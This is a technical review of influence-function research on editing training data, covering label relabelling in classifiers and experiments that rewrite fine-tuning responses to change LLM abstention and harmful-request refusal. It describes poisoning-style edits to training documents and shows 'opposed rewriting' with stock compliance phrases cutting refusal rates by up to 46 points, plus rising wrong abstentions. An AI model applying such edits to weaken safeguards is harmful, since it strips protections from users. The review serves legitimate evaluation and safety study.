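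Kong and colleagues train a classifier until it converges, then score every training example by its influence on the loss over a clean validation set. They count an example as harmful if its score predicts that giving it more weight would raise this loss by more than a threshold. Some harmful examples have the wrong label, while others have the right label but look so unlike the rest of their class that they mislead the model. The researchers relabel both kinds and train again.

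### The predicted gain over deletion

With two classes, there is only one other label to choose. If the model gives probability $p$ to the current label, the loss on the example is $-\log p$, and relabelling changes it to $-\log(1-p)$. The gradients of these two losses point in exactly opposite directions:

$$\nabla_\theta\left[-\log(1-p)\right] = -\frac{p}{1-p}\,\nabla_\theta\left[-\log p\right].$$

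If $g$ is the original gradient, relabelling therefore changes the sum of the gradients by $-g/(1-p)$, and deletion changes it by $-g$. The predicted effect of relabelling is $1/(1-p)$ times that of deletion, or 2 times when $p$ is 0.5, 10 times when it is 0.9 and 100 times when it is 0.99. If deleting an example is predicted to lower the test loss, relabelling it is predicted to lower the loss further. This is the core of Kong and colleagues' proof that relabelling works better than deletion.

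In the example of the hundred unanswerable questions, $p$ is 0.9 for the answering examples, which is why rewriting them shifted the gradient ten times as much as deleting them.

With more than two classes, somebody has to decide what the new label should be. Kong and colleagues avoid picking a single class. If $m$ is the current label, $K$ the number of classes and $p_k$ the model's probability for class $k$, the new label is zero for class $m$ and

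$$y'_k = \frac{\log(1 - p_m)}{(K-1)\,\log p_k}$$

for every other class. Suppose the model gives 0.7 to the current label and 0.2 and 0.1 to the other two. The new label is then 0, 0.37 and 0.26. These values don't add up to 1, which Kong and colleagues accept because they want a lower test loss and are not trying to recover the true label. The formula makes the loss equal to $-\log(1-p_m)$, as in the case of two classes, so the new label effectively means "anything except class $m$". (Strictly, this equality lasts only if the developer recomputes the label as the model's probabilities change. A label computed once and then kept gives the right loss at the start of retraining but a different gradient.)

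This kind of relabelling is similar to gradient ascent, since its gradient is the original example's gradient multiplied by a weight of $-p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives the old label. But this weight shrinks towards zero as the model stops predicting the old label, so training has a natural stopping point.

The proof has the same weaknesses as influence scores because it assumes that the model has converged, that each change is very small, that the effects of separate examples add up, and that the validation set comes from the same distribution as the test set. Relabelling departs much further from the assumption of small changes than deletion does. For an example with $p = 0.99$, relabelling has the same initial effect on the parameters as giving the example a weight of $-99$. *Generalized Influence Functions for Better Model Change Estimates* (Lyu, Jang and colleagues,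 2023) identifies another source of error in real edits. The formula predicts large changes in nearly flat directions, and these changes also affect parameters that have little to do with the edited data. In the paper's deletion experiments, updating only 10% of the parameters preserved up to 2.1 percentage points more accuracy than competing influence-based updates.

### Tests on clean and corrupted labels

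Kong and colleagues tested logistic regression on ten datasets, ranging from 683 breast cancer records to 14.6 million records of advertising clicks. Relabelling gave the lowest test loss on nine of them, including one tie. The labels in these datasets were clean, and on eight of the ten the loss fell by less than 5%. The largest gain was on the breast cancer data, where relabelling cut the loss from 0.091 to 0.065 and deletion cut it to 0.073.

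They also trained two image networks: LeNet, which is small and old, and a larger convolutional network (CNN). MNIST contains handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 contains small photographs of ten kinds of object.

| Test loss | Data unchanged | Harmful examples deleted | Harmful examples relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet | 0.028 | 0.026 | 0.025 |
| MNIST, CNN | 0.032 | 0.029 | 0.028 |
| CIFAR-10, LeNet | 1.164 | 1.172 | 1.263 |
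| CIFAR-10, CNN | 0.774 | 0.786 | 0.605 |

Relabelling helped the CNN a lot on CIFAR-10 but made LeNet worse. Kong and colleagues think this is because LeNet classifies these photographs too poorly to identify the harmful ones. Deleting examples based on LeNet's influence scores did almost no damage, though. A mistaken relabelling does more harm than a mistaken deletion because it adds a bad example, rather than just removing one good example among thousands, and the factor of $1/(1-p)$ magnifies mistakes as much as gains.

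Relabelling can also raise the loss when the selector is good but the developer changes too many examples. In a clean set of 11,684 images of ones and sevens, relabelling the 71 highest-scoring images lowered the test loss from 0.0245 to 0.0207. With a lower threshold, the method relabelled 530 images and the loss rose to 0.0903. A developer who wants to flip one prediction, rather than lower the average loss, may need to change very few labels. Yang, Xu and Yu (2023), in *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction*, studied binary classifiers with a convex loss and found that relabelling fewer than 2% of the training points was always enough.

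The gains were much larger when Kong and colleagues corrupted the labels on purpose. With 40% of the labels in the digit data flipped, the test loss was 0.52 without relabelling, 0.34 with relabelling guided by 100 clean validation images, and 0.085 with 1,000. Much of the improvement depends on the clean images. A developer with 1,000 trustworthy labels could also train on them directly, but the comparison does not include that option.

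They found influence scores inaccurate and slow to compute for deep networks with corrupted labels. Scoring the CIFAR-10 images with the CNN took seven to nine hours. They switched to a simpler selector, which treats the examples with the highest training loss in each batch as mislabelled and takes under a second. They then compared relabelling with two published methods that also use the training loss to find suspect examples. One trains only on the remaining examples, and the other applies gradient ascent to the suspect ones. The table gives the CNN's test accuracy on CIFAR-10, averaged over the last ten of 200 epochs.

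| Share of labels corrupted | No correction | Deletion | Gradient ascent | Relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 71.8% | 78.9% | 81.6% | 82.9% |
| 40% | 55.6% | 70.9% | 74.4% | 77.3% |
| 60% | 35.6% | 62.8% | 66.3% | 67.5% |
| 80% | 16.9% | 20.3% | 24.3% | 25.4% |

Deletion accounts for most of the improvement at the three lower noise levels. At 40% noise, it adds about 15 points and relabelling adds another 6. The methods may differ in other details, so the gaps between neighbouring columns do not isolate the effect of each treatment.

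### Labels that people disagree about

In Kong and colleagues' noise experiments, every image had a known correct label. In *InfFeed*, Banerjee, Sarkar and colleagues (2024) instead applied influence-based relabelling to tasks where annotators often disagree: detecting hate speech, sarcasm and irony, and judging whether a post supports or opposes something. They used six datasets, with BERT and its lighter version DistilBERT as classifiers.

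Their method relabels examples by a vote. They train a model on one part of the training data and, for each example in the other part, find the most influential examples in the first. The labels of those examples decide the new label, by a simple or weighted vote. The model then trains further on the relabelled part. The relabelling changed about 5% of the labels.

With BERT, weighted voting raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by 1.8 to 3.4 points over ordinary training, but some of that gain came from training in two stages. Banerjee and colleagues also trained models in two stages without changing the labels. Compared with this baseline, relabelling raised F1 by an average of 2.2 points for BERT and 0.4 for DistilBERT, and it lowered DistilBERT's score on the irony dataset by 2.5 points. Each test set had only 500 posts, so the DistilBERT result is hard to distinguish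 from no effect.

They also flipped about 5% of the labels at random, which lowered BERT's score by 8 to 22 points. This shows how much bad labels can hurt, but it is a poor test of the selector because it changes both which examples get new labels and what those labels are. A better control would relabel examples by a vote of their nearest neighbours, since the method looks for influential examples only among the 100 nearest neighbours.

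The new labels aren't always clearly better. Banerjee and colleagues present as a success one correction that moves a post containing an ethnic slur from "hate speech" to "normal". They also found that the influential examples sometimes shared only surface words with the post.

In another experiment, people chose the new labels. A model labelled half of the training data, and annotators rechecked only the examples that influence scores flagged as damaging, which led to 7 to 21 new labels per dataset. Accuracy rose by 0 to 4 points, compared with 2 to 9 points when people had labelled everything. That is a good result for so little work if it holds up, but Banerjee and colleagues did not compare it with rechecking the same number of random examples.

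### From labels to text

*Infusion* (Rosser, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea from changing labels to editing the content of training documents. It studies the security risk that someone could use influence functions to choose small edits to existing documents that change a model's behaviour. The edits reliably changed behaviour only in image classifiers. In language models, they shifted some probabilities but rarely changed a prediction. Rosser and colleagues suspect that errors in the influence estimates compound and that text is harder to optimise because its tokens are discrete. They call the language results weak and describe the method as better at bringing out a model's existing tendencies than at installing new ones.

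In the original experiment, on an image classifier, the effect generally became weaker when Rosser and colleagues lengthened the retraining from one epoch towards ten. They attribute this to the model having more updates in which to recover. Luo and colleagues write that the effects also diminished with longer training on language models, though the question is still open. Rosser and colleagues see no good evidence that the changes would survive full pretraining or later fine-tuning.

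Making small edits to a response is very different from replacing all of it. A developer who wants to replace whole responses can't just reuse Kong and colleagues' method. If a response has 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.5, the probability of the whole response is about one in a million. A target that means "anything except this response" would then have a weight of about minus one millionth, so adding it to the data would achieve almost nothing beyond deleting the response. For text, the developer has to supply a particular new response, and the result depends on what the model learns from it.

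Preference data are closer to the two-class case, because a developer can switch which of two responses is labelled as better. For an ordinary instruction, by contrast, a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{94}$ different 20-token responses. Training on any response that shows the desired behaviour also teaches the model a wording, a tone and a length. Luo and colleagues drew their abstentions from a pool of differently worded templates so that the results would not depend on one stock phrase. They consider rewriting most natural for behaviours with a clear replacement, such as abstention and refusal. It is much less clear what a developer should write to make a model more tactful, and two developers who rewrote the same examples could end up with quite different models.

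## Teaching models to abstain: both levers on the same examples

A developer who wants a model to abstain can write replacement responses in bulk, because the same "I can't give a reliable answer" fits almost any unanswerable question. Luo and colleagues used such responses to compare reweighting and rewriting directly. In separate training runs, they doubled, deleted or rewrote the same selected examples, then measured how often the resulting models abstained. They used four open-weight models: OLMo2-1B and OLMo2-7B from the Allen Institute for AI, Qwen3.5-2B from Alibaba and Gemma3-4B from Google. All four are small by current standards, with about 1 to 7 billion parameters.

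### The training data and the selected examples

Every run started from the pretrained model and made one pass through the same 64,000 examples in the same order, in 500 training steps of 128 examples each. The examples came from the Tülu 3 mixture, an open collection of instruction data. *DynamixSFT* (2025) reports about 930,000 examples in a version of the full mixture, more than a third of them maths problems. About 10,000 come from CoCoNot, a dataset of requests that a model shouldn't simply comply with. If the 64,000 examples have the same proportions, roughly 700 come from CoCoNot, so the unmodified data already teach some abstention.

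Three hundred held-out questions define the target of the influence scores. Luo and colleagues took them from three public datasets, CoCoNot, SelfAware and KUQ. Most of the questions either have no known answer or rest on a false premise. A DeepSeek model then wrote a target response to each question. Its instructions were to express uncertainty in one short sentence, without explaining the uncertainty or mentioning the topic.

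The team selected 1,600 examples from each end of the ranking, or 2.5% of the data, and several random sets of the same size. In one predicted-helpful example, the user asks for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, and the assistant declines because she is fictional. In one predicted-harmful example, the user asks whether two obscure pieces of music are similar "or not something you know". The assistant ignores this chance to say it doesn't know and compares them confidently, but only in general terms.

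Aligned rewriting replaces the response with one that shows the target behaviour, in this case abstention, and opposed rewriting replaces it with one that shows the opposite. The table shows whether each change should raise or lower abstention.

| Change | Predicted-helpful examples | Predicted-harmful examples |
|---|---|---|
| Double the weight | More abstention | Less abstention |
| Delete | Less abstention | More abstention |
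| Aligned rewriting | More abstention | More abstention |
| Opposed rewriting | Less abstention | Less abstention |

For doubling and deletion, these expectations come from the influence scores. For rewriting, the scores only determine which examples the team rewrote. The expectations come from the new response, so they are the same at both ends of the ranking.

### How the team measured abstention

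Luo and colleagues took their evaluation questions from AbstentionBench (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 20 datasets with both questions a model should answer and questions it shouldn't. They used 100 questions from each of 18 datasets and repeated the evaluation at ten points during training. A judge model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, decided whether each response was an abstention. The main measure is recall, the share of the unanswerable questions on which the model abstains.

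Kirichenko and colleagues checked their judge, a smaller Llama model, against human labels and found it was right 88% of the time. Two stronger judges did about equally well. Luo and colleagues switched to a newer judge and report no such check. The small samples also add some error. Kirichenko and colleagues compared the full benchmark with a reduced version that has 100 questions from each dataset. On questions with unknown answers, a Llama model's recall was 0.83 on the reduced version and 0.79 on the full one, and on subjective questions it was 0.65 and 0.73. Each model's recall is therefore uncertain by several points, although a comparison of two models on the same questions should be more accurate.

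CoCoNot appears in the training data, the target questions and the benchmark, though with different questions in each. Kirichenko and colleagues warn that this overlap confounds abstention results for models trained on the Tülu data. The overlap can't explain a difference between two of Luo and colleagues' runs, because both use the same mixture. But the evaluation still favours changes to examples that resemble CoCoNot, and the effects could be smaller on questions from an unrelated source.

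### Doubling and deleting

Changing the weights did not reliably change abstention. Luo and colleagues report these results as curves over training. In all four models, the curves for doubling and deletion were unstable and did not consistently move in the predicted direction, and some moved in the opposite direction.

The team also tried weights other than 0 and 2, but abstention did not change steadily with weight, and the two ends of the ranking did not show the expected contrast. They then changed 800 or 3,200 examples instead of 1,600. Changing more examples did not produce a larger effect, and in several cases it moved abstention further in the wrong direction. For instance, doubling the predicted-harmful examples or deleting the predicted-helpful ones should have made the models abstain less, but sometimes made them abstain more. Neither method reliably beat the same change to random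 examples at any size.

The small effect of doubling isn't surprising, because doubling raises the selected examples' share of the total weight only from 2.5% to 4.9% and doesn't change what their responses teach. The failure of deletion is more interesting, because the predicted-helpful set should include many of the examples that teach abstention. Deletion may have failed because the data contain many other refusals. *DynamixSFT* lists two safety datasets that together make up 11% of the mixture, which would be almost 7,000 of the 64,000 examples. Many of these presumably decline harmful requests in words much like those of an abstention, so a model trained without the 1,600 deleted examples could still learn how to decline from the safety data. This would explain a weak effect but not one in the wrong direction, which might be due to training noise or incorrect scores.

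### Aligned rewriting

For aligned rewriting, Luo and colleagues also report exact figures. The last two columns of the table give the selection advantages in percentage points, calculated from the unrounded recalls.

| Model | Unmodified data | Random set rewritten | Predicted-helpful set rewritten | Predicted-harmful set rewritten | Advantage, helpful | Advantage, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
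| OLMo2-1B | 35.4% | 38.5% | 43.0% | 49.0% | 4.4 | 10.5 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5% | 47.6% | 56.1% | 63.2% | 8.5 | 15.6 |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.0% | 47.5% | 62.8% | 49.3% | 15.3 | 1.9 |
| OLMo2-7B | 46.9% | 50.2% | 59.7% | 63.3% | 9.5 | 13.1 |

The better of the two selected sets raised recall by 14 to 21 points over the unmodified data, while random rewriting raised it by no more than 5.5 points. Most of the effect therefore depended on which examples the team rewrote. In the example with a hundred unanswerable questions, by contrast, rewriting random examples worked almost as well as choosing them carefully, because an abstention suited every question. A random set from the Tülu data consists mostly of maths problems, code and ordinary requests, and training a model to refuse a maths problem teaches it little about questions that nobody can answer.

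Most of the recalls correspond to a whole number of questions out of 610, so the table probably pools all the unanswerable questions in the evaluation. With 610 questions, the sampling error of one recall is about 2 points. Gemma3-4B's advantage of 1.9 points on the predicted-harmful set is therefore indistinguishable from zero, and OLMo2-1B's advantage of 4.4 points on the predicted-helpful set is not much clearer. The other six advantages are too large for sampling error to explain. Variation between training runs is harder to judge because the model appears to have been trained only once on each selected set.

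The effect of rewriting also grew with the number of examples. For both aligned and opposed rewriting, 3,200 examples generally produced the largest change in the intended direction and 800 the smallest. This pattern is good evidence that the new responses caused the change, because noise would be unlikely to produce it in both directions.

### Wrong abstentions

A model can raise its recall by abstaining more often, so precision matters as well. Precision, the share of a model's abstentions that were appropriate, fell in every model after aligned rewriting of either selected set. Luo and colleagues describe this drop as minor and point out that the F1 score was higher with the selected sets than with random ones in all four models.

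The cost looks larger in terms of individual questions. If a model has recall $R$ and precision $P$, then for every unanswerable question in the test it makes

$$R\,\frac{1-P}{P}$$

abstentions on questions that it should have answered. The table applies this formula to the set that raised recall most in each model. The last two columns give the additional abstentions, compared with the unmodified data, per 100 unanswerable questions in the test.

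| Model and rewritten set | Precision before | Precision after | Additional right abstentions | Additional wrong abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B, harmful | 66.3% | 61.7% | 13.6 | 12.4 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, harmful | 74.6% | 63.8% | 15.7 | 19.6 |
| Gemma3-4B, helpful | 72.5% | 66.0% | 20.8 | 16.4 |
| OLMo2-7B, harmful | 77.0% | 67.7% | 16.4 | 16.2 |

The models wrongly declined roughly one more question for each additional question they rightly declined. These numbers are approximate because the published F1 scores don't follow exactly from the published precision and recall, which suggests that some of the figures are averages over datasets. But the published accuracy supports them. Accuracy here appears to be the share of all questions that the model was right to answer or right to decline, and it hardly changed, going from 70.1% to 70.0% for OLMo2-7B and from 69.1% to 68.5% for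 Qwen3.5-2B. If recall rose by 16 points while accuracy stayed the same, the model must have got worse on the answerable questions.

Whether this is a good trade depends on the application. A wrong abstention does little harm if the user can look up the answer elsewhere, but an invented drug dose could do a great deal. Random rewriting was a much worse trade in Qwen3.5-2B, where it left recall unchanged but lowered precision from 74.6% to 67.2%, so it only added wrong abstentions.

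A system prompt might get the same result with less work. Kirichenko and colleagues wrote one that describes when a model should not answer, and it raised recall in several models without a significant loss of precision. Luo and colleagues do not compare rewriting with prompting. A model of one or two billion parameters may follow such a prompt less reliably than the larger models Kirichenko and colleagues tested.

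### Opposed rewriting

Opposed rewriting lowered recall, much more on selected examples than on random ones. A developer would rarely want this effect, but it shows that rewriting can move the behaviour in either direction.

However, the replacement responses make the result harder to interpret. Luo and colleagues drew them from a pool of 20 generic statements such as "Absolutely, I am fully ready to comply with your request." These statements contain no answer. With 1,600 examples, each one appears about 80 times in the data. A model that learned to reply this way would stop abstaining, so its recall would fall, but it would not be inventing answers. A more natural test would use confident, specific and wrong answers, which are the behaviour developers worry about.

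Aligned rewriting has a milder version of this problem. Its pool contained 80 refusals, deliberately generic enough to follow any question, so each appears about 20 times. Under the benchmark's judging instructions, a plain "I don't know" counts as an abstention, and Luo and colleagues' judge follows the same approach, so a model that repeats a stock refusal scores as well as one that explains that Alice is a fictional character. The original CoCoNot responses often give such explanations. Rewriting them could make a model less informative while its recall goes up, and the published measurements would not show the loss.

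### Effects that fade and effects that grow

The effect of aligned rewriting also differed in timing between the two ends of the ranking. Rewriting predicted-helpful examples often produced a large effect early in training, which then gradually shrank. The effect of rewriting predicted-harmful examples could take longer to appear but was still growing at the later checkpoints. Gemma3-4B was an exception, since rewriting the predicted-helpful examples had the larger effect at the end.

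The curves plot the difference in recall between a rewritten run and the unmodified run at the same step. A shrinking difference could mean that the rewritten model lost some of its tendency to abstain, or that the unmodified model caught up as it saw more of the abstentions already in the data. The second explanation seems plausible for the predicted-helpful examples. Some of these already contain abstentions, so rewriting may mainly have helped the model learn sooner what it would have learned by the end of the run anyway. But many of the predicted-harmful examples teach the model to answer when it shouldn't, and the unmodified model keeps learning from them until the last step, so there is no reason to expect it to catch up.

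Luo and colleagues call the effects of rewriting persistent, meaning they lasted to the end of the same training run. The rewritten examples are spread over the whole run, averaging about three in each batch of 128, so the model never trains for long without one. This is a weaker kind of persistence than keeping the behaviour after the examples stop.

It is also unclear whether the effects would survive the later training stages that most developers add. Kirichenko and colleagues evaluated a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters at each stage of the Tülu 3 recipe. Its average recall was 0.43 after SFT, 0.53 after training on preferences between responses, and 0.51 after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The ten-point gain from preference training is comparable to many of the effects of rewriting, so a later stage could plausibly outweigh them.

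### Which examples are worth rewriting

An obvious alternative to influence scores is to look for unanswerable questions directly. Luo and colleagues trained a probe for unanswerability on a separate set of questions, then used it to score the training examples. Examples from both ends of the influence ranking scored well above the training-data average, which shows that the influence scores reflected something related to unanswerability. However, these examples were not the ones with the highest probe scores.

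The team next rewrote the examples with the highest probe scores. Opposed rewriting worked about as well as it did on the influence-selected examples, but aligned rewriting achieved little. Luo and colleagues' explanation is that many of the highest-scoring examples already abstain. If, say, 1,000 of the 1,600 did, aligned rewriting would turn only 600 answers into abstentions, while opposed rewriting would turn 1,000 abstentions into answers. The team does not report how many of the examples abstain, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

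By the same reasoning, predicted-harmful examples should be better targets for aligned rewriting than predicted-helpful ones, because fewer of the predicted-harmful examples already abstain. They were better targets in three of the four models. Gemma3-4B showed the opposite, which may be partly because it ranks some examples in the opposite way to the other models. Between 12.5% and 15.2% of its predicted-harmful examples are among the predicted-helpful examples of each of the other three models, a far larger overlap than for most other pairs of models. But that is at most about 240 of 1,600 examples, which seems too few to explain the whole reversal.

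In OLMo2-1B, the team compared influence scores with a longer list of selectors: TRAK, the gradient dot product, its cosine version, gradient size, loss, the probe and random selection. They also ranked examples by the absolute value of the influence score, which mixes strongly positive and strongly negative scores. Under aligned rewriting, both versions of the influence score had the largest effects late in training, and most of the other selectors stayed much closer to random selection. Under opposed rewriting, the probe had a stronger effect at first but soon lost its lead.

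Influence scores did better here than most of the earlier evidence would suggest. The curvature correction, which the gradient dot product lacks, seems to have made a real difference, although it made almost none in the tests by Li and colleagues. Because the absolute value worked well, the result also suggests that the size of a score matters more than its sign when choosing examples to rewrite. The sign predicts the effect of training on the original response, but rewriting replaces that response.

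But the list leaves out the simplest alternative, a judge model that checks each example for an unanswerable question with a confident answer. According to the team's explanation, those examples have the most room for improvement. The probe detects only whether the question is unanswerable, so it can't distinguish them from examples that already abstain. A developer could combine the probe with a filter that removes existing abstentions, which would take much less compute than calculating influence scores for 64,000 examples. Without a comparison with these alternatives, the experiment shows that influence scores work well for finding suitable examples, but not that a developer needs them.

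The scores may also reflect something other than unanswerability. Sindlinger and colleagues point out that a training example can score highly because it shares a feature with the test case that only tends to accompany the property of interest. Here, every target response is a short, formal sentence about not being able to answer, so some examples may rank highly because their responses have a similar style, whatever the question was.

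### Influence scores after rewriting

To see how rewriting changes what an example teaches, Luo and colleagues recalculated the influence scores with the new responses. They kept the model, the target gradient and the curvature fixed, using the final checkpoint of the unmodified run, and replaced only the gradient of the training example. In the notation of the influence formula, the score changes by

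$$\Delta \mathcal{I}_f = -\,\nabla_\theta f(\theta)^\top H^{-1}\left[\,g(x, \tilde{y}) - g(x, y)\,\right].$$

Aligned rewriting raised every group's scores. The scores of the predicted-harmful examples rose most, and their average went from negative to positive. Scores from two separately trained models could not have been compared in this way, because each model would have its own curvature and target gradient, and either could cause a difference in the scores.

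Using only one checkpoint makes the comparison uneven, because that model has already trained on the original responses but not on the new ones. The team therefore added a second test based on a Bayesian version of the influence score, which needs no curvature matrix. They made many small random changes to the parameters around a checkpoint and, after each change, recorded the loss on the training example and the loss on the target questions. The measure is the correlation between these two losses. If changes that lower one tend to lower the other, learning the example should help the model abstain. They used the same parameter changes for both versions of each example. At every checkpoint, the aligned responses had a higher correlation than the originals, for examples at both ends of the ranking.

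These tests confirm that the new responses push the model in the intended direction. This is unsurprising, because the target responses and the replacements are both short, generic statements of uncertainty, so learning one should raise the probability of the other after almost any question. The larger shift for the predicted-harmful examples is more informative, because it fits their stronger effect in most of the retrained models.

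### Other kinds of question and general ability

Luo and colleagues divided the benchmark into four kinds of question. Rewriting the selected examples helped most on questions with unknown answers and questions with false premises, the two kinds they had used as targets. It helped much less on subjective questions and on questions whose context lacks a necessary detail. Kirichenko and colleagues give an example of the last kind: how much of a drug to give a dog, when the prescription is per kilogram and the user doesn't mention the dog's weight. On such questions, rewriting selected examples often raised abstention less than rewriting random ones.

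The differences between kinds of unanswerable question support Luo and colleagues' conclusion that the models did not simply learn to refuse more often. But the fall in precision shows that the models also declined more answerable questions, so the change was less targeted than this comparison alone suggests.

The narrow effect is also a limitation, because rewriting aimed at other kinds of question did not reliably improve abstention on questions with missing context. Developers using the Tülu data most need an improvement on these questions. Kirichenko and colleagues found that SFT on the data sharply lowered abstention on them, possibly because the data contain few such examples. A developer could include questions with missing context among the targets and recompute the ranking, but nobody has tested how well that works.

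Rewriting had little effect on general ability in OLMo2-1B, the only model whose general ability the team reports. On HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, every version scored between 62.7% and 62.9%. Scores on two sets of science questions changed by less than 2 points. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 38.7% to between 35.5% and 37.1%. The largest fall followed random aligned rewriting, which would have replaced the solutions to several hundred maths problems with refusals. But accuracy also fell by 1.7 to 2.7 points after rewriting the selected sets, which probably contain far fewer maths problems. All the rewritten versions are compared with one unmodified run, so an unusually good result in that run could account for part of the gap.

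### Rankings from another model

Influence scores for a large model take a lot of compute, so it would be useful if a small model could supply the ranking. The overlap between OLMo2-1B and OLMo2-7B was 41.5% for their 1,600 predicted-helpful examples and 49.5% for their predicted-harmful ones, compared with 2.5% expected by chance. Overlap was generally lower between models from different families.

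Luo and colleagues then used the OLMo2-1B ranking to choose which examples to rewrite for the other three models. For both aligned and opposed rewriting, this ranking was sometimes more and sometimes less effective than the model's own, but it generally worked much better than random selection. A developer might therefore score the data once with a one-billion-parameter model and use the scores for larger models, though the largest model tested had only 7 billion parameters and all four trained on the same data.

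The result also suggests that the exact choice of examples doesn't matter very much. Even the two OLMo models disagreed about more than half of the examples, yet rewriting either selection had a substantial effect. The data probably contain many more than 1,600 good targets, so a simpler selector might find enough of them.

### Unequal doses and missing controls

Luo and colleagues conclude that the influence-selected examples can change behaviour substantially, but that reweighting doesn't exploit that potential. The results support the practical part of this conclusion. With the same 1,600 examples and training budget, aligned rewriting moved abstention in the intended direction in all four models, but doubling and deletion did not do so reliably. The explanation is less certain, because doubling and rewriting differ in more than one way.

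Doubling and rewriting the same number of examples are not equally strong changes. As the comparison of gradients showed, a new response to which the model assigns low probability can have a much larger gradient than a second copy of one it already predicts. The runs with other weights only partly correct for this difference. Weighting the original responses more heavily did not produce the expected effect, but those responses may contain too little of the right behaviour for any weight to help.

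Rewriting random examples only partly controls for the presence of the new sentences in the data. A refusal is a good response to an unanswerable question but a bad one to a maths problem, and the model has to learn when to refuse and when not to. The advantage over random sets therefore combines the effect of choosing examples by influence score with the benefit of putting refusals where they make sense, which any method that finds unanswerable questions would share. Using a random sample of unanswerable questions that had been answered confidently as the control would separate the two effects.

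The team also never changed the weights of the rewritten examples. If doubling their weight raised abstention further and halving it reduced the effect, reweighting would work well once the responses were right, and the weak results for doubling would reflect what the original responses teach. If changing the weight made no difference, the weakness would lie in reweighting itself. Going from 1,600 to 3,200 rewritten examples strengthened the effect, which makes the first outcome more likely because the increase also doubled the total weight of the new responses.

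A related run would add the new pairs and keep the old ones. Deleting the selected examples had no reliable effect, so most of rewriting's effect probably comes from the new responses. If so, a developer could append 1,600 suitable abstentions to the dataset without changing the existing responses. The model would then see contradictory responses to some of the questions, and the run would measure how much that weakens the effect.

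## Refusing harmful requests: stronger effects and their cost

Luo and colleagues repeated their comparison with refusal of harmful requests as the target behaviour, using only OLMo2-7B. Refusals are as easy to write in bulk as abstentions, but here the model has to decline because an answer could do harm, even if it knows the answer. Rewriting examples again changed behaviour far more than doubling or deleting them. However, the version that made the model refuse more harmful requests also seems to have made it refuse many more harmless ones.

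### Changes from the abstention test

The influence scores now estimated each example's effect on the log-probability of refusing 300 held-out harmful prompts, 100 each from HarmBench, WildJailbreak and WildGuard. For aligned rewriting, the team wrote 100 refusal templates that had to mention safety rules or harmful content. Each template appeared about 16 times across the 1,600 rewritten examples. Opposed rewriting used the same 20 empty statements of readiness to comply as before.

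The target responses were not all clear safety refusals. One target prompt asks for code that generates the network packets for EternalBlue, a known Windows exploit, and the response declines because it lacks "the specific data or framework", which is closer to an abstention. If many targets are like this, the scores will partly pick out examples that teach the model to decline for any reason.

Five of the nine safety benchmarks in the evaluation measure how often the model refuses harmful requests. Many of these requests are jailbreaks, which disguise a request to get past a model's refusals. Three of the five benchmarks share a source with the target prompts. *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes the training recipe and a very similar set of tests, reports that a fourth, Do-Anything-Now, combines jailbreak templates with harmful behaviours from HarmBench. Only the TrustLLM jailbreak set comes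 from elsewhere.

The Tülu data already contain many safety examples, so Luo and colleagues looked only at the early part of fine-tuning, while the model's safety scores were still rising. The results therefore don't show whether the effects last to the end of the run. Measuring early may also make the predicted-helpful examples look more effective, since rewriting them often had a large early effect on abstention that later shrank.

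### Refusals of harmful requests

The table gives the share of harmful requests refused on two benchmarks and the mean over all five. For ToxiGen, a separate classifier instead checks the model's output for toxic language, and a higher score means less of it.

| Change to the data | Examples | WildJailbreak, harmful | HarmBench | Mean of five | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 79.2% | 84.1% | 80.5% | 95.8% |
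| Aligned rewriting | Predicted-helpful | 88.0% | 85.9% | 84.9% | 92.7% |
| Aligned rewriting | Predicted-harmful | 83.1% | 83.8% | 81.8% | 95.6% |
| Aligned rewriting | Random | 79.5% | 84.4% | 79.7% | 96.0% |
| Opposed rewriting | Predicted-helpful | 33.4% | 41.6% | 45.5% | 78.7% |
| Opposed rewriting | Predicted-harmful | 47.1% | 58.4% | 54.9% | 83.9% |
| Opposed rewriting | Random | 34.6% | 63.1% | 54.9% | 93.6% |
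| Doubling or deletion | Any of the three sets | 76.3–79.3% | 80.6–86.3% | 77.2–80.0% | 91.9–96.5% |

Aligned rewriting of the predicted-helpful examples raised refusals on WildJailbreak by 8.8 points. This gain is clearly real, since the benchmark's 2,000 harmful prompts keep the sampling error below 1 point. On HarmBench, the model refused about six more prompts out of 320, which could easily be chance. The mean rose by 4.4 points, much less than the 14 to 21 points that the best rewritten sets gained on abstention. This is partly because the unmodified model already refused most of these harmful requests.

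Doubling or deleting examples barely changed the scores. Doubling the predicted-helpful examples should have increased refusals, but the mean fell by 1.9 points. Luo and colleagues also note that doubling the predicted-harmful examples sometimes improved safety, contrary to the prediction. The clearest case is HarmBench, but the improvement there is only seven prompts, which is weak evidence of a real effect. Deletion was no more useful here, although refusal was the only behaviour it changed in the OLMo 3 experiments.

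Opposed rewriting had by far the largest effects, but many of them did not depend on influence scores. On WildJailbreak, rewriting random examples lowered refusals by 44.6 points, almost as much as rewriting the predicted-helpful ones (45.8 points) and more than rewriting the predicted-harmful ones (32.1 points). Luo and colleagues do not discuss this result. Selection did matter on HarmBench, where rewriting the predicted-helpful set lowered refusals twice as much as rewriting the random set. Averaged over the five benchmarks, rewriting the predicted-harmful set did no more damage than rewriting the random one.

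The random control is weaker than in the abstention test, because each intervention probably had only one random set. On the two benchmarks with 250 scored prompts, every result for a random set is a whole multiple of 1/250, which an average over several sets would rarely produce.

On ToxiGen, selection accounts for nearly all of the effect. Opposed rewriting of randomly chosen examples gave a score of 93.6%, within the range of the runs that only changed weights, while both selected sets brought the score far below that range. The difference between benchmarks may come from what each one measures. A reply that only promises to comply is not a refusal, but it isn't toxic or useful to a criminal either. Training on 1,600 such replies, whatever the instructions, may be enough to make a model start by agreeing, but only the selected examples made it write much more toxic text.

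The team could test this explanation with the judge they already use, introduced in *WildGuard* (2024), because it assesses separately whether a response is a refusal and whether it is harmful. If the random set mainly taught empty agreement, the share of harmful responses should have risen much less than the refusal rate fell.

### Refusals of harmless requests

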